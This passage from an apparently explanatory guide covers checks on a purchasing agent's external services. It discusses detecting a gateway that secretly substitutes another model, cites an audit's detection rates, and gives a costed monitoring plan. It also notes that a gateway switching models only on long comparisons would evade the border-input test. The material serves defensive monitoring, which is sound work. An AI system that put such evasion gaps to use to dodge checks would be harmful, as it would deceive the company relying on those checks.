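A report should claim only what the evidence supports. After a border-input alarm, the company can say that the replies changed on a certain date. After the tests above, it can say that the gateway answered 156 of 200 questions correctly, compared with 180 through a direct connection. If a fingerprint matches another model, it can say that the replies are more like that model's than the advertised model's. It can allege a broken promise if it has both the promise and evidence of the breach.

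Accusing a provider of substituting another model requires particular care. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* describes an audit that asks models for random numbers and strings, because models differ in which ones they produce. When another model answered 30% of requests, the audit detected the substitution 85% of the time on average using 80 requests, excluding pairs of models that were hard to tell apart. Its false-alarm rate was 1.7%. But it also distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same open-weight model, which the researchers attribute to quantization and differences in the serving software. A customer who treated every flag as a swapped model would have wrongly accused many of these providers.

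The report should include the exact requests and replies, the times, the software versions and settings, and the results of the replacement tests, so that the provider can try to reproduce the fault. The company should keep some of its private probes out of the report, since it will need them to check whether the repair worked.

### What the agent may do alone

The agent should be free to take steps that use few resources, can be reversed and were approved in advance. It can reject a malformed result, retry a request, query a second approved database, hold an order and record an alarm. It can also switch to a backup that the overseer has tested, as long as it reports the switch.

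The overseer should decide whether a component is at fault, change the alarm thresholds, approve new providers and resume work after a stop. The overseer should also cancel past orders and contact the provider when needed, because these actions affect other people and may have legal consequences. The agent's judgement is least reliable when its own model is the degraded component. Even with a healthy model, most of its flags may be false, as Kraishan's experiments suggest, so an agent that could replace providers on its own suspicion would often drop good ones.

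### A plan for the purchasing agent

Suppose the company places 1,000 orders a year. A hundred of them are worth over $10,000, and each of these comes with a contract to summarise. Staff time costs $40 an hour, a price lookup or model call 2 cents, a search 1 cent and a contract summary 50 cents. The model is an open-weight one that the company buys through a gateway. The company could adopt this plan:

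| Check | When | Services, per year | Staff, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format, range and date of every result | On arrival | $0 | $0 |
| Price in a second database, and in a third if they differ | Before each order | $21 | $0 |
| Written quote from the supplier | Before each large order | $0 | $500 |
| Second summary of the later half of the contract | Before each large order | $50 | $0 |
| Border inputs, sent through the gateway | Hourly | $1 | $0 |
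| 200 private probes, with a cumulative-sum chart | Weekly | $208 | $800 |
| API-TAIL audit | Quarterly | $3 | $0 |
| Comparison with two other search engines; model probes from two accounts | Twice a year | $22 | $400 |
| Investigation of six alarms | When needed | $96 | $960 |
| **Total** | | **$401** | **$2,660** |

The budget assumes that the databases disagree on 5% of orders, writing 400 new probes takes 20 hours, and each investigation takes four hours and 800 model calls. It excludes initial programming. The figure for *API-TAIL* includes GPU time at $3 an hour. Doubling the audit to 400 requests would add little to the cost, and in one of the paper's tests with long replies, it raised the power to detect 10% substitution from 69% to 93%.

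The plan costs $3,061 a year, or about $3 per order, and 87% of that is staff time. Each investigation costs $176, so reducing false alarms saves more than cutting tests. For example, an hourly test with five border inputs would cause about nine false alarms a year, and repeating each failed test immediately would prevent nearly all of them.

If the agent chooses a $131 chair over a $125 rival because the first was listed at $118, the company loses $1,200 on an order of 200. The plan pays for itself if it prevents three such mistakes a year. A company with a tenth as many orders could keep the checks on individual orders for about $57 a year and the border inputs and audits for another $4, and use the probes only to investigate alarms.

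On Tuesday, the first database returns $118 and the other two return $131, so the agent uses $131 and records the disagreement. The supplier's quote confirms the price before the order goes out. The second contract summary includes the late-delivery clause on page 31, which the first summary left out.

If the gateway sends every request to the smaller model, the next border-input test will probably fail twice, and the agent will hold the order while the overseer runs the probes. If the gateway switches models only for long comparisons, the border-input test won't catch it. The weekly probes are more likely to catch the switch because they resemble the company's real requests, but the alarm may come after Tuesday's order.

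The plan would probably miss the biased search ranking on Tuesday, because the company compares search engines only twice a year. The agent can limit the damage by collecting offers from all the suppliers on the list and sorting them by total delivered cost, so a supplier gains nothing from being at the top. A supplier the search engine leaves out would still lose the sale.
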